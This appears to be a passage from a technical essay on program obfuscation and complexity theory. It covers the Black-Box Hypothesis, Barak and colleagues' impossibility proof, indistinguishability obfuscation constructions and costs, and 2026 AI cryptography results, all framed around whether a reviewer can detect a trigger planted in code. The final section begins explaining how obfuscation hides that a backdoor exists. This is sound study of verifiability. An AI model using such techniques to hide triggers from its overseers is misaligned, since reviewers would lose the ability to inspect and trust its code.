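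If P equaled NP, pseudorandom generators could not exist. A seed is short evidence that a string is an output of the generator G, so recognizing outputs is a problem in NP. Under P = NP, an efficient algorithm could recognize them and would almost never accept a random string. One-way functions could not exist either, for the same reason, and the producer could not hide a trigger in a circuit from an efficient reviewer who has the code.

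However, the reviewer would still need the code. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) notes that anyone who can only run a program needs about 2ⁿ tries to find out whether any n-bit input triggers it, or about 2ⁿᐟ² with a quantum computer. This would be true even if P equaled NP. Rice's theorem would also still apply to unbounded programs, and a polynomial-time algorithm might be too slow to use.

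Basu and Sabin (2026) warn in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk if AI solves P versus NP. That would be true only if the answer were P = NP and the proof provided a practical algorithm. A proof that P and NP differ would not break any encryption or show that backdoors can stay hidden.

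Such a proof looked far off in mid-2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June that nobody had a workable approach. The article also describes a barrier from 1994. Most known techniques for proving that a problem needs large circuits would, if they could separate P from NP, also yield a way to break pseudorandom generators. So if secure generators exist, those techniques cannot separate P from NP.

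Even assuming P and NP differ, it is also unknown how much the code helps an efficient reviewer. Barak and colleagues conjectured that it never helps much with semantic properties of circuits, a claim now called the Black-Box Hypothesis. If the conjecture holds, an efficient reviewer who can decide such a property from the code could also decide it by running the circuit and knowing its size. For example, one run is enough to decide whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input.

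The hypothesis implies that P and NP differ, so proving it is at least as hard as settling P versus NP. Disproving it may also be hard, because Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that certain kinds of counterexample would yield much smaller circuits for circuit satisfiability than any now known.

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, proved a version of the hypothesis for much weaker reviewers, without unproved assumptions. Their reviewers are circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, which cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s unless they are enormous. The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. For any semantic property that some circuits have and others lack, one can turn a string y into a circuit that counts the 1s in y, then behaves like a circuit with the property if the count is odd and like one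 without it if the count is even. A reviewer that could recognize the property could therefore determine whether the count is odd, so these weak reviewers cannot decide any such property.

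## The impossibility of virtual black-box obfuscation

A producer who has to hand over the source may try to make it useless to a reader. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite any program so that its text revealed nothing beyond what running it would reveal. The reviewer of the access routine would then again have to guess 128-bit strings. In 2001, Barak and colleagues defined this ideal precisely and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

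Cryptographers had wanted such a tool for decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, suggested that a "one-way compiler" might turn an ordinary encryption program, with its secret key inside, into an unreadable one that its owner could publish. Anyone could then encrypt messages that only the owner could decrypt. A company could also sell a program without revealing the secret algorithm it relied on.

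### The definition

An obfuscator O is an algorithm, usually a randomized one, that turns a circuit C into another circuit O(C). It is a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

1. O(C) computes the same function as C.
2. The size of O(C) is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of C.
3. For every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) and outputs one bit, there is an efficient algorithm S, called the simulator, that outputs 1 about as often without seeing any code. S knows the size of C and can run C on inputs of its choice. For every circuit C, the difference

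|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S(size of C, black-box access to C) = 1]|

must be negligible in the size of C.

The simulator makes precise the idea that a reader learns nothing more from the text than from running the program. Whatever A concludes from reading O(C), S could have concluded by running C. The limit on size rules out publishing a table of all the outputs, which would reveal only the function but would have 2¹²⁸ rows for 128-bit inputs.

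Barak and colleagues considered several versions of the third condition and chose the weakest, in which A answers a yes-or-no question. If A may output anything, the definition fails trivially, because A can output the program it received. A simulator that can only run a complicated function usually cannot write a program for it, so it cannot match A. That failure is little evidence of whether obfuscation can protect a secret. The yes-or-no version is the easiest for an obfuscator to satisfy, so if it is impossible, the stronger versions are too.

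### Running one program on another

The proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β, each drawn at random. Let both be 128 bits long:

```
C(x):
    if x = α:        return β
    otherwise:       return 000...0

D(P):
    if P(α) = β:     return 1
    otherwise:       return 0
```

The program C outputs β on input α and on no other input. The program D takes the code of another program P as input and tests whether P outputs β on α.

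Someone who holds code for both programs can run D on C and get 1 without understanding either program. This works no matter how thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them, because the scrambled C still maps α to β and the scrambled D still tests for that.

Someone who can only run the two programs will almost certainly see only zeros. C returns something else only when its input is α. D does so only when its input is a program that maps α to β, and any program the person submits has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of outputting the random string β on α.

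Suppose C is replaced with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input. Someone limited to queries cannot tell the pair C, D from the pair Z, D except with negligible probability. Someone with the code can run D on the other program, which gives 1 for C but 0 for Z unless β is all zeros. A simulator, which can only make queries, behaves almost identically in the two cases, so it cannot match both results.

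D might run forever on a program P that never stops, so the proof limits D to a set number of steps. For Turing machines, the second condition also limits how much an obfuscator may slow a program down, which guarantees that the obfuscated C finishes before D reaches its limit.

This argument involves two obfuscated programs, while the definition speaks of one. Combining them is easy:

```
F(b, x):
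    if b = 0:   return C(x)
    if b = 1:   return D(x)
```

Anyone who holds a program for F can fix b at 0 to get a program for C, fix b at 1 to get a program for D, and run the program for D on the program for C. This completes the proof for Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length.

### Fitting a circuit into its own input

The proof is harder for circuits because their inputs have a fixed length. Fixing b at 0 in the obfuscated F gives a circuit for C that is just as large. Its description is too long to fit into the input of D, because D is only a part of F. Giving D a longer input also makes F larger, so the description never fits.

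Barak and colleagues solved this by having D examine C one gate at a time. The new D contains a secret encryption key and answers three kinds of request:

```
start(i):               return an encryption of bit i of α
gate(op, c, d):         decrypt c and d, apply op to the two bits,
                        return an encryption of the result
finish(c1, ..., c128):  if these decrypt to β, return α
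                        otherwise, return 000...0
```

The holder of the code makes 128 start requests and receives α in encrypted form. They then send D one gate request for each gate in the circuit for C, in order, and end up with an encryption of C's output on α. That output is β, so finish returns α. If the scrambled circuit for C has a million gates, the whole attack takes 1,000,129 requests, each short enough for D to accept. The holder then runs the circuit on α and checks whether the output is all zeros, as it always is with Z in place of C.

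A person limited to queries can also send gate requests to have D evaluate any circuit on the encrypted α. But they don't have a circuit for C, so they can run C only on strings they can write down, and the encryption hides α from them.

This step relies on one-way functions, which cryptographers can use to build encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can use the gate service. Ordinary encryption is enough because D has the key and does the computing, whereas fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key. The theorem so far is that if one-way functions exist, no VBB obfuscator for circuits exists.

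For efficient obfuscators, the proof does not need to assume that one-way functions exist, because an efficient VBB obfuscator would imply that they do. Suppose that such an obfuscator exists. Pick a random string α and a random bit b, and obfuscate the circuit that outputs b on α and 0 on everything else. It is easy to compute the scrambled circuit from α, b and the obfuscator's random choices, but reversing that computation would reveal b. A person limited to queries would almost never hit α and could only guess b, so by the third condition a reader of the scrambled circuit cannot do noticeably better. The computation is therefore a one-way function, and the impossibility proof applies.

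This last argument does not apply to an obfuscator with unlimited running time, because the process would no longer be easy to carry out. Ruling out such an obfuscator still requires assuming that one-way functions exist.

### Programs that give up their source

Adding one more component to the construction yields programs that nobody can obfuscate even slightly. The component returns the source of D and another random string, γ, when its input is α, and zeros otherwise. The gate-by-gate attack recovers α from any program that computes the same function as the combined one, however it was rewritten. The attacker then uses α to get β, the source of D, and γ, which are all the parts needed to rebuild the original source exactly. Barak and colleagues put the time this takes at roughly the square of the rewritten program's running time.

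Someone who can only query the program cannot efficiently distinguish γ from a fresh random string, even when shown both. Running the program therefore never helps determine the first bit of γ, a yes-or-no fact about what the program computes, although any version of its code reveals that bit.

Letting the obfuscator make mistakes does not help either. Suppose the scrambled program only has to be right on each input with probability 1 − ε over the obfuscator's random choices. The attack's gate requests depend on how the obfuscator has laid out C, so an obfuscator could predict them and corrupt exactly those answers. To prevent this, the attacker can replace each encrypted bit with a fresh random encryption of the same bit before sending it. Each request then reveals only two bits and one of 16 gate types. The obfuscator cannot corrupt the answers to any of these 64 combinations without making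 errors far too often. The attack still recovers the source with probability at least 1 − ε·p, where p is a polynomial in the length of the secret strings. Barak and colleagues left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if it only had to be right on most inputs.

Restricting the definition to simple programs does not make it achievable either, unless the programs are very simple. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, unobfuscatable programs exist even among constant-depth threshold circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of gates. Each gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron. The counterexample needs only about as much computing power as a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A class of programs too weak to contain the counterexample would also be too weak for much of cryptography.

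The construction also defeats several of the intended uses of obfuscation. Any secure digital signature scheme can be changed so that each signature includes two extra items: the output of an unobfuscatable program on the message, and the signing key combined with γ so that only someone who knows γ can read it. The scheme remains secure against anyone who only collects signatures, but anyone who obtains a program that signs, however scrambled, can extract γ and then the key. Barak and colleagues built encryption schemes with the same defect, so Diffie and Hellman's idea cannot work as a general recipe, although cryptographers found other ways to build public-key encryption.

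### What follows for a reviewer

The theorem shows that a reviewer can sometimes learn more from a program's source code than from any feasible amount of testing, and that no tool for rewriting code can remove this advantage for every program.

The theorem offers much less protection against a particular producer. C closely resembles the planted line in the access routine, and the attack exposes C's trigger only because D is supplied with it. A producer with a trigger to hide would leave D out. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can hide programs like C, which respond to a single secret string, almost completely. The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator by showing a single family of programs on which it fails. A producer who wants to plant something needs only one program that can be obfuscated, and is free to choose which one.

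The theorem also does not imply that a skilled enough reviewer can understand every program. The attacker in the proof follows a fixed procedure that reveals the secrets of one specially built family of programs and is useless on others. In the live-or-dead branch from the previous section, the reviewer can read every line and still cannot tell whether a trigger exists.

The result rules out an obfuscator that hides everything about every program. It does not rule out obfuscators that hide a great deal about most programs, or one particular thing about all of them, so the common summary "obfuscation is impossible" is a misreading. Barak and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their counterexample somewhat contrived and proposing weaker definitions to which their proof does not apply. One of these was indistinguishability obfuscation, which only has to make equal-sized programs that compute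 the same function look alike. Research on it grew rapidly after a 2013 paper by Sanjam Garg and colleagues, and *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) surveys the progress that followed.

It is less clear how much comfort a producer can take from the word "contrived". In their 2005 paper *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai argued that most programs of interest probably cannot be obfuscated either, if the reader may have information beyond the scrambled program. Real reviewers usually have such information, such as documentation or an earlier version of the code. However, their definition demands more of the obfuscator than the original one does, so proving that it can't be met is a weaker result. A program can fail to meet this definition and still keep its trigger secret from a particular reviewer.

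### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

People often take Rice's theorem to mean that the only useful thing to do with a program is run it. The Black-Box Hypothesis, which Barak and colleagues called a scaled-down Rice's theorem, applies this idea to circuits and efficient reviewers. Under this hypothesis, if an efficient reviewer can decide a semantic property of a circuit from its code, the reviewer can also decide it by running the circuit.

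The existence of a VBB obfuscator would have implied the hypothesis. Suppose an algorithm decides a property of C by reading its code. Given O(C) instead, it would still answer correctly, because O(C) computes the same function. By the third condition, a simulator that only runs C would give the same answer with nearly the same probability. The impossibility theorem rules out this proof but does not refute the hypothesis.

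If one-way functions exist, however, the hypothesis is false for promise problems, which are questions that an algorithm has to answer correctly only for certain inputs. One example is the question "Is the first bit of γ a 1?", with the promise that the circuit computes the same function as one of the unobfuscatable programs. An algorithm with the code recovers γ and answers correctly, but one limited to queries can only guess.

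The same example does not settle the original hypothesis, which allows no promise about the input circuit. Given a circuit outside the promise, the recovery procedure may return a meaningless answer, and two circuits that compute the same function may get different answers because their gates are arranged differently. The procedure would then not decide a semantic property. Rebuilding the supposed original source and checking that it computes the same function as the given circuit would fix this, but checking whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete in general, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it here.

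The gloss on Rice's theorem, that reading a program's code reveals no more than running it, is closer to true when time is unlimited. Barak and colleagues proved that if any algorithm can decide a promise problem about what Turing machines compute by reading their code, another algorithm can decide it by running the machine, provided it knows the length of the code. The second algorithm lists every machine of that length, eliminates those whose behavior differs from what it has observed, and applies the code-reading algorithm to the rest, continuing until the answer is the same for all of them. This takes far too long to be practical. If the second algorithm doesn't know the length, the claim is false, because a program's length alone carries information about what it could be computing.

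Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan had earlier sought a version of Rice's theorem for circuits by restricting it to counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. For example, a reviewer with a staff list of 40 entries might want to check that a circuit accepts exactly 40 strings. Borchert and Stephan proved that every counting property that some circuits have and others lack is UP-hard. UP consists of the NP problems in which each question has at most one solution. Factoring can be stated this way because a number has only one prime factorization, so an efficient way to decide any such counting property could also be used to factor large numbers efficiently. Later work, including *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* by Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe, strengthened these results.

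Impagliazzo and colleagues used a related idea to show why a counterexample to the hypothesis would be so remarkable. Take the property "accepts an odd number of strings". A clean routine for 40 staff members accepts 40 strings, and one with a single extra credential accepts 41, so an efficient algorithm that decided this property from the code would catch the extra credential. It would also solve circuit satisfiability, in three steps:

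1. Given a circuit that may or may not have a solution, apply a randomized method that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986. It produces a short list of new circuits. If the original has no solution, neither does any circuit on the list. If it has one or more, then with probability at least one half, some circuit on the list has exactly one.
2. Combine each circuit on the list with a known circuit, so that the known circuit's output flips wherever the listed one outputs 1.
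3. Ask whether the known circuit has the property before and after the change. If the verdict differs, the original circuit has a solution.

For other properties, flipping a circuit's output at a single position may not change whether the circuit has the property. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore flip the output at a random position and require the known circuit to be sensitive, meaning that a flip at any one of many positions would change whether it has the property. Every nontrivial counting property has a small circuit that is sensitive at at least half of all positions. So if an efficient algorithm could decide any one such property from the code, polynomial-size circuits could solve circuit satisfiability.

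For properties in general, a counterexample requires a circuit that is sensitive at exponentially many positions but is not itself exponentially large. Such a counterexample would give circuits for satisfiability whose size grows more slowly than any exponential. That would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3SAT takes time 2^(αn) for some constant α > 0. Most researchers believe this hypothesis, according to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011).

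Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy. One direction is simple, because an efficient satisfiability algorithm would itself be a counterexample. The other is unproved, because a counterexample might lack a small circuit with enough sensitive positions. Chapman and Williams proved an equivalence for a variant in which the analyzed programs are nondeterministic circuits, which accept an input if some setting of extra, hidden inputs makes them output 1. When the circuits analyzing these programs have polynomial size, the variant holds exactly when polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in NP. In 2021, Chapman and Williams described the original hypothesis as still a major open problem.

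The answer is clear for some restricted kinds of program. One is the read-once branching program, a flowchart that tests one input bit at each step and never tests the same bit twice along a path. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that the hypothesis is false for these flowcharts, without relying on unproved assumptions. Every path from the start to "accept" corresponds to an input that the program accepts, so a reviewer can find one by tracing arrows, in time proportional to the size of the chart. A tester who can only run the program might need 2¹²⁸ runs to find the same input. By contrast, having the code helps little with monotone read-once formulas, which combine inputs with AND and OR and use each input once, because an algorithm can reconstruct such a formula exactly from about n² queries, where n is the number of inputs.

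## Indistinguishability obfuscation: definition, constructions and cost

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker requirement than virtual black-box obfuscation. The obfuscated program may reveal a great deal, as long as it does not reveal which of several equivalent versions it was made from. Cryptographers can now build iO from long-studied assumptions, but nobody has yet run it on a large program.

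### Two circuits, one function

Here are two circuits with three input bits:

```
C0(a, b, c) = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)
C1(a, b, c) = (a AND (b OR c)) AND a
```

Both circuits output 1 on 101, 110 and 111, and 0 on the other five inputs. Both have three gates, but the last gate of C1 is padding that does nothing, added because the definition only compares circuits of equal size.

An efficient randomized algorithm iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if its output always computes the same function as its input and if, for every pair of circuits C0 and C1 that have the same size and compute the same function, iO(C0) and iO(C1) are computationally indistinguishable. Any efficient test's advantage in telling them apart must be negligible in a security parameter that the user sets, so the definition makes sense even for small circuits. The definition does not guarantee indistinguishability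 for two circuits that disagree on even one input.

Barak and colleagues noticed that a slow version of iO is easy to build. The obfuscator lists all circuits from smallest to largest, in dictionary order within each size, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as its input. It produces the same output for C0 and C1, so even a reader with unlimited time cannot tell which one was obfuscated. But the number of circuits grows exponentially with their size, and checking whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could find the smallest equivalent circuit, so iO would exist even though one-way functions would not.

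iO can also hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, discuss ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest chart of this kind, and an efficient algorithm can reduce any chart to it. That algorithm is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator for these flowcharts. However, if the function returns 1 on a single secret string, anyone can read the string off the smallest chart by following the path to 1.

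### Why iO is the best possible

Despite this, no other obfuscator with output of similar size hides more than iO. Suppose another obfuscator O′ hides a fact about a program C. If we pad C to the size of O′(C), the two programs have the same size and compute the same function, so their iO obfuscations are indistinguishable. Anyone who has O′(C) could run iO on it, so iO(O′(C)) reveals nothing that O′(C) does not. The iO obfuscation of the padded C must therefore hide the fact too.

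Goldwasser and Rothblum formalized this idea. An obfuscator O is best-possible if, for every efficient learner L, there is an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C1)) and S(C2) are indistinguishable whenever C1 and C2 have the same size and compute the same function. Whatever someone can learn from the obfuscated program, they could also learn from any program that has the same size as the original and computes the same function.

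For efficient obfuscators, this definition is equivalent to iO. Given an indistinguishability obfuscator, let S obfuscate C2 and pass the result to L. Conversely, given a best-possible obfuscator, let L output what it receives. O(C1) and O(C2) are each indistinguishable from S(C2), and so from each other. The first half of the proof fails for the dictionary-order method because S must be efficient and so cannot run an inefficient obfuscator.

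Efficient iO almost certainly cannot be secure against readers with unlimited computing time. Goldwasser and Rothblum also proved that such security, even just for 3SAT formulas, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP that most theorists believe has infinitely many levels.

"Best possible" is a relative guarantee. Every version of an unobfuscatable program reveals its source, including the one iO produces. But if any method can hide a trigger, a producer can get the same protection from iO without knowing the method.

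### From multilinear maps to well-studied assumptions

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for general-purpose iO in 2013. Their obfuscator first turns the program into a long product of matrices, with each input bit selecting which matrices to use. It then scrambles the matrices and encodes their entries with a multilinear map. The map lets anyone add the hidden numbers, multiply them a fixed number of times, and test whether the result is zero, but is meant to reveal nothing else.

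The early constructions produced extremely large programs. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), they turned a formula with s gates into a matrix product of length about s^3.64 and an obfuscated program of size about s^10.92, and later work cut the program size to s^5. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with 100 gates would grow to about 10²² units under the first bound and 10¹⁰ under the second.

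The available multilinear maps also turned out to be insecure. They hid numbers under random noise, and each successful zero test leaked an equation about that noise. Attackers collected enough of these equations to recover the secrets. Designers patched the maps, but attackers broke several of the patches.

Meanwhile, Huijia Lin and others reduced the number of multiplications the maps had to support. Lin's first construction, in 2016, needed maps of degree 30, and later ones needed only degree 3. They aimed for degree 2 because cryptographers already had bilinear maps, which allow one multiplication of hidden numbers and come from well-studied elliptic curves.

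Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, reached that goal. Their construction is secure if four problems are hard:

- Learning With Errors (LWE). The attacker sees many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small error, and has to tell them from random ones. For example, suppose the secret numbers are 5 and 8 and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Then 12·5 + 45·8 = 420, which leaves remainder 32. The attacker might see 12, 45 and 31, where the error is −1. Without errors, a few such equations would reveal the secret.
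- Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) over a large field. The errors here are rare but can be any size. With ℓ secret numbers, a fraction 1/ℓ^δ of the equations are wrong, for some constant δ between 0 and 1. If ℓ = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, one equation in 100 is wrong. An attacker who picks 10,000 equations and hopes that all are right succeeds with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.
- A pseudorandom generator in NC⁰. This is a generator in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits, perhaps five. The output must also be substantially longer than the seed, with n^(1+τ) bits for a seed of n bits and some constant τ > 0.
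- Symmetric External Diffie-Hellman (SXDH). A bilinear map takes one hidden number from each of two groups and produces their product in hidden form. SXDH requires that, within either group, someone who sees hidden versions of x and y cannot tell a hidden version of xy from that of a random number.

The proof assumes subexponential hardness, which is stronger than the usual assumption. For example, LWE with k secret numbers must resist even attackers that run for 2^(k^β) steps, for some constant β > 0.

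### The route through functional encryption

The construction first builds functional encryption, in which a key for a function f lets its holder compute f(x) from an encryption of x and learn nothing else about x. To obfuscate a circuit C, the producer publishes a ciphertext that encrypts C and an empty string, one key for each input bit, and a final key. The first key turns the ciphertext into two new ones, which encrypt C with the string "0" and C with the string "1". The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of the input, applies the second key to it, and so on. After the last bit, the user holds an encryption of C and the whole input x, and the final key reveals C(x).

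With 128-bit inputs, the keys could lead to 2¹²⁸ different ciphertexts, but each run follows a single path of 128 steps. Encryption must take less work than the functions the keys compute, or the work would multiply at every level.

Earlier researchers had shown how to build all this from LWE, SXDH, a generator in NC⁰ and a second generator they did not yet have, whose output is a degree-2 polynomial in the secret part of its seed. The degree could not exceed 2 because a bilinear map can multiply hidden numbers only once. An ordinary generator whose output bits each depend on five seed bits may have degree 5.

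Jain, Lin and Sahai use LPN to lower the degree. They publish a random matrix A and the masked seed b = sA + e + σ, where σ is the seed, s is a much shorter secret and e is zero almost everywhere. Replacing σ with b − sA in the generator gives a polynomial of degree 5 in s, with public coefficients. Since s is short, they can precompute all products of up to three of its entries and store them in the private seed. Every term is then a product of at most two stored numbers. The replacement gives wrong outputs where e is not zero, but these are rare enough to fix with a short list of corrections, and unpacking that list also takes only degree 2.

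Later versions need fewer assumptions. In 2022, the same three researchers dropped LWE and used a slightly different assumption about bilinear maps. In 2024, Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan also replaced the generator in NC⁰ with a sparse form of LPN, in which each equation involves only a few of the secret numbers.

A large quantum computer would break all three constructions, because it could break the bilinear maps. Other researchers therefore try to build iO from lattices alone. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and LWE is at least as hard as certain problems about them. These constructions need newer assumptions, typically that LWE stays hard even when the attacker receives certain hints. For example, *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) cites a 2025 candidate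 that combines an older lattice problem called NTRU with a new one called Equivocal LWE. Such assumptions have a mixed record. Several papers have attacked one of them, evasive LWE, although some schemes that rely on it remain unbroken.

### Why the proofs lose so much security

A security proof for iO is a reduction, meaning a procedure that turns any successful attack on the obfuscator into an algorithm for a supposedly hard problem. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* (2022), describe a well-known argument for why an efficient reduction is so hard to find. (This is Abhishek Jain. Aayush Jain worked on the 2020 construction.)

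A cheater can pick two programs that agree everywhere except on one secret input x*, then tell their obfuscations apart by running them on x*. This does not break iO, which guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions. But a reduction that cannot detect the difference between the programs would work with the cheater just as it would with a real attacker, and would solve the hard problem. Because the cheater is efficient, the hard problem would then have an efficient solution even without an attack on iO.

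To avoid this, the reduction seems to need to check whether the two programs are equivalent, which is a coNP-complete problem. The known general proofs in effect check the inputs one by one, so they lose a factor of about 2ⁿ in security for n-bit inputs.

This is why the assumptions have to be subexponential. Suppose that breaking LWE with k secret numbers takes 2^√k steps, and that a producer wants 128 bits of security for a program with 128-bit inputs. Then √k must be at least 128 + 128 = 256, so k must be at least 65,536. For 1,000-bit inputs, k rises to about 1.3 million. The producer must also fix the maximum input length in advance.

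Jain and Jin stress that the argument about the cheater is not a formal proof. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) makes a related argument rigorous in a quantum setting. It pairs an attacker that has unlimited computing power with an efficient imitation that the reduction cannot distinguish from it. If the reduction works with the unlimited attacker, it also works with the imitation, and the reduction and the imitation together break the assumption efficiently.

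Jain and Jin avoid the barrier for programs that have a short proof of equivalence. They turn that proof into a chain of circuits leading from one program to the other, each differing from the next in only a few gates. In the easy case of the two circuits above, one step factors out a and another adds the redundant gate. The obfuscator works gate by gate and preserves the circuit's layout, so the security proof can replace one small piece at a time. Each replacement only requires checking that the old and new pieces are equivalent, which is quick because the number of gates in each piece grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The security loss therefore does not depend on the input length.

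The method extends to programs that accept inputs of any length if their equivalence has a proof in Cook's theory PV, a logical system from 1975 that formalizes reasoning with polynomial-time algorithms. Some equivalent programs have no such proof. For example, when the constant h in the live-or-dead branch is random, nobody knows a short proof that deleting the branch does not change the program's behavior.

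In 2025, Jain, Jin and colleagues used proofs that programs are equivalent to make obfuscated programs smaller (*On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*). Many programs have a long public part and a short secret. With this method, the obfuscated part grows only with the secret, provided that the programs it must make indistinguishable have a PV proof of equivalence. The paper also gives the first construction in which the obfuscated program is less than twice as large as the original for a large class of useful programs. Another 2025 construction, by Ma, Dai and Shi, makes both the size and the running time of the obfuscated program almost proportional to the combined size of the circuit and the proof. These results describe growth as programs get larger and leave out constant factors that can be enormous.

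### What obfuscation costs in practice

In a 2017 experiment, researchers obfuscated a program that takes 32 bits and outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. The original needs 31 AND gates. At a security level of 80 bits, the obfuscated version took 23.5 minutes to produce and filled 11.6 gigabytes, though it ran in 77 milliseconds. A plain table of the function's outputs for all 2³² inputs would take about half a gigabyte and reveal nothing except the function. The researchers also estimated that an obfuscated version of the standard AES encryption circuit, at 128 bits of security, would fill 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to encrypt a single block.

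A table of every output is not feasible for longer inputs. In 2017, another team obfuscated programs that read 80 bits and could, for example, search them for any of 100 patterns. Obfuscating one program took about 23 days and 400 gigabytes of memory. The result took up 9 terabytes and needed almost 25 minutes to process each input. The team said the security of its scheme was poorly understood. Programs that only check whether selected bits match a secret pattern take much less computation to obfuscate. One implementation obfuscated a 64-bit program of this kind in 6.7 hours, and the result ran in 2.5 seconds.

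More recent work has removed one bottleneck, but general iO is still impractical. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace the repeated encryption at each input bit with matrix multiplication. In the latest revision, from June 2026, they estimate that this makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time, and functional decryption takes up nearly all the rest. Even if the step took a microsecond, a full run would last more than 10²⁷ seconds, or about two billion times the age of the universe. Suegami and colleagues describe iO as far from practical.

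PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to implement this approach. In its 2026 roadmap for the *Machina iO* project, PSE set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter, which it called the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". PSE listed the roadmap as 10 percent complete.

For now, a reviewer would probably notice if a program were protected by general-purpose iO, because applying the 2017 tools to the access routine would turn a few lines of code into terabytes. This overhead is an engineering limit, though, and AI systems that can find new cryptographic algorithms may also find much more efficient obfuscators.

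### Do the 2026 results threaten iO?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the papers' results came from unreleased Claude models.

Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry that makes cryptography faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new algorithm exploits this symmetry, which the best practical attacks ignore. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, gives the running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), ignoring polynomial factors, where n measures the size of each structured block and k is the number of blocks.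 With k fixed, this running time grows much more slowly than that of any previously known attack.

The 2020 construction is not affected because it uses plain LWE, in which every entry of the matrix is random, so there is no structure to exploit. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and that its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. A quantum attack on LWE would add little to the risk, because quantum computers already threaten the construction's bilinear maps. The 2022 and 2024 versions do not assume LWE.

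The results also do not affect other forms of obfuscation based on plain LWE, such as lockable obfuscation, which hides programs that release a message only when a computation produces a secret value.

The candidates that use structured lattices are worth re-examining. One is the 2025 proposal based on NTRU, because Ryan lists FN-DSA, an NTRU-based signature scheme, among the schemes whose security analysis the results could affect. Whether the attack applies to the proposal depends on its exact ring and parameters. The same is true of implementations that replace plain LWE with a structured version to save time, as the 64-bit pattern matcher did.

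The immediate danger is small even there, since CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the current US standards. But the group expects improvements, and a scheme promoted mainly for its resistance to quantum computers should not depend on a problem that a quantum algorithm solves almost efficiently as n grows.

In a second AI result, from October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions of kSAT formulas, which generalize 3SAT to clauses of k conditions, in subexponential time. This may seem to threaten iO, which assumes subexponential hardness. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses the algorithm to attack versions of LWE without a quantum computer. The attack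 takes about 2^(N/√log N) steps, where N is the size of the encoded problem.

But iO only requires that attacks taking 2^(N^β) steps fail for some β > 0, which may be well below 1. For large N, N/√log N is greater than N^β for every β below 1, so an attack this slow is compatible with the assumption. The algorithm also has no practical effect. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

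The refutation matters more for the Black-Box Hypothesis. Some counterexamples to this hypothesis would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that version has been refuted, so the contradiction is no longer a reason to doubt that they exist.

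## How obfuscation can hide that a trigger exists

A reviewer cannot tell whether the branch is live or dead, but they can see it and delete it. To prevent this, the producer has to make a program with the branch look like one without it. Cryptographers can do this under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption for programs that reject almost every input, and with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) for programs in general.

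### Hiding one secret string

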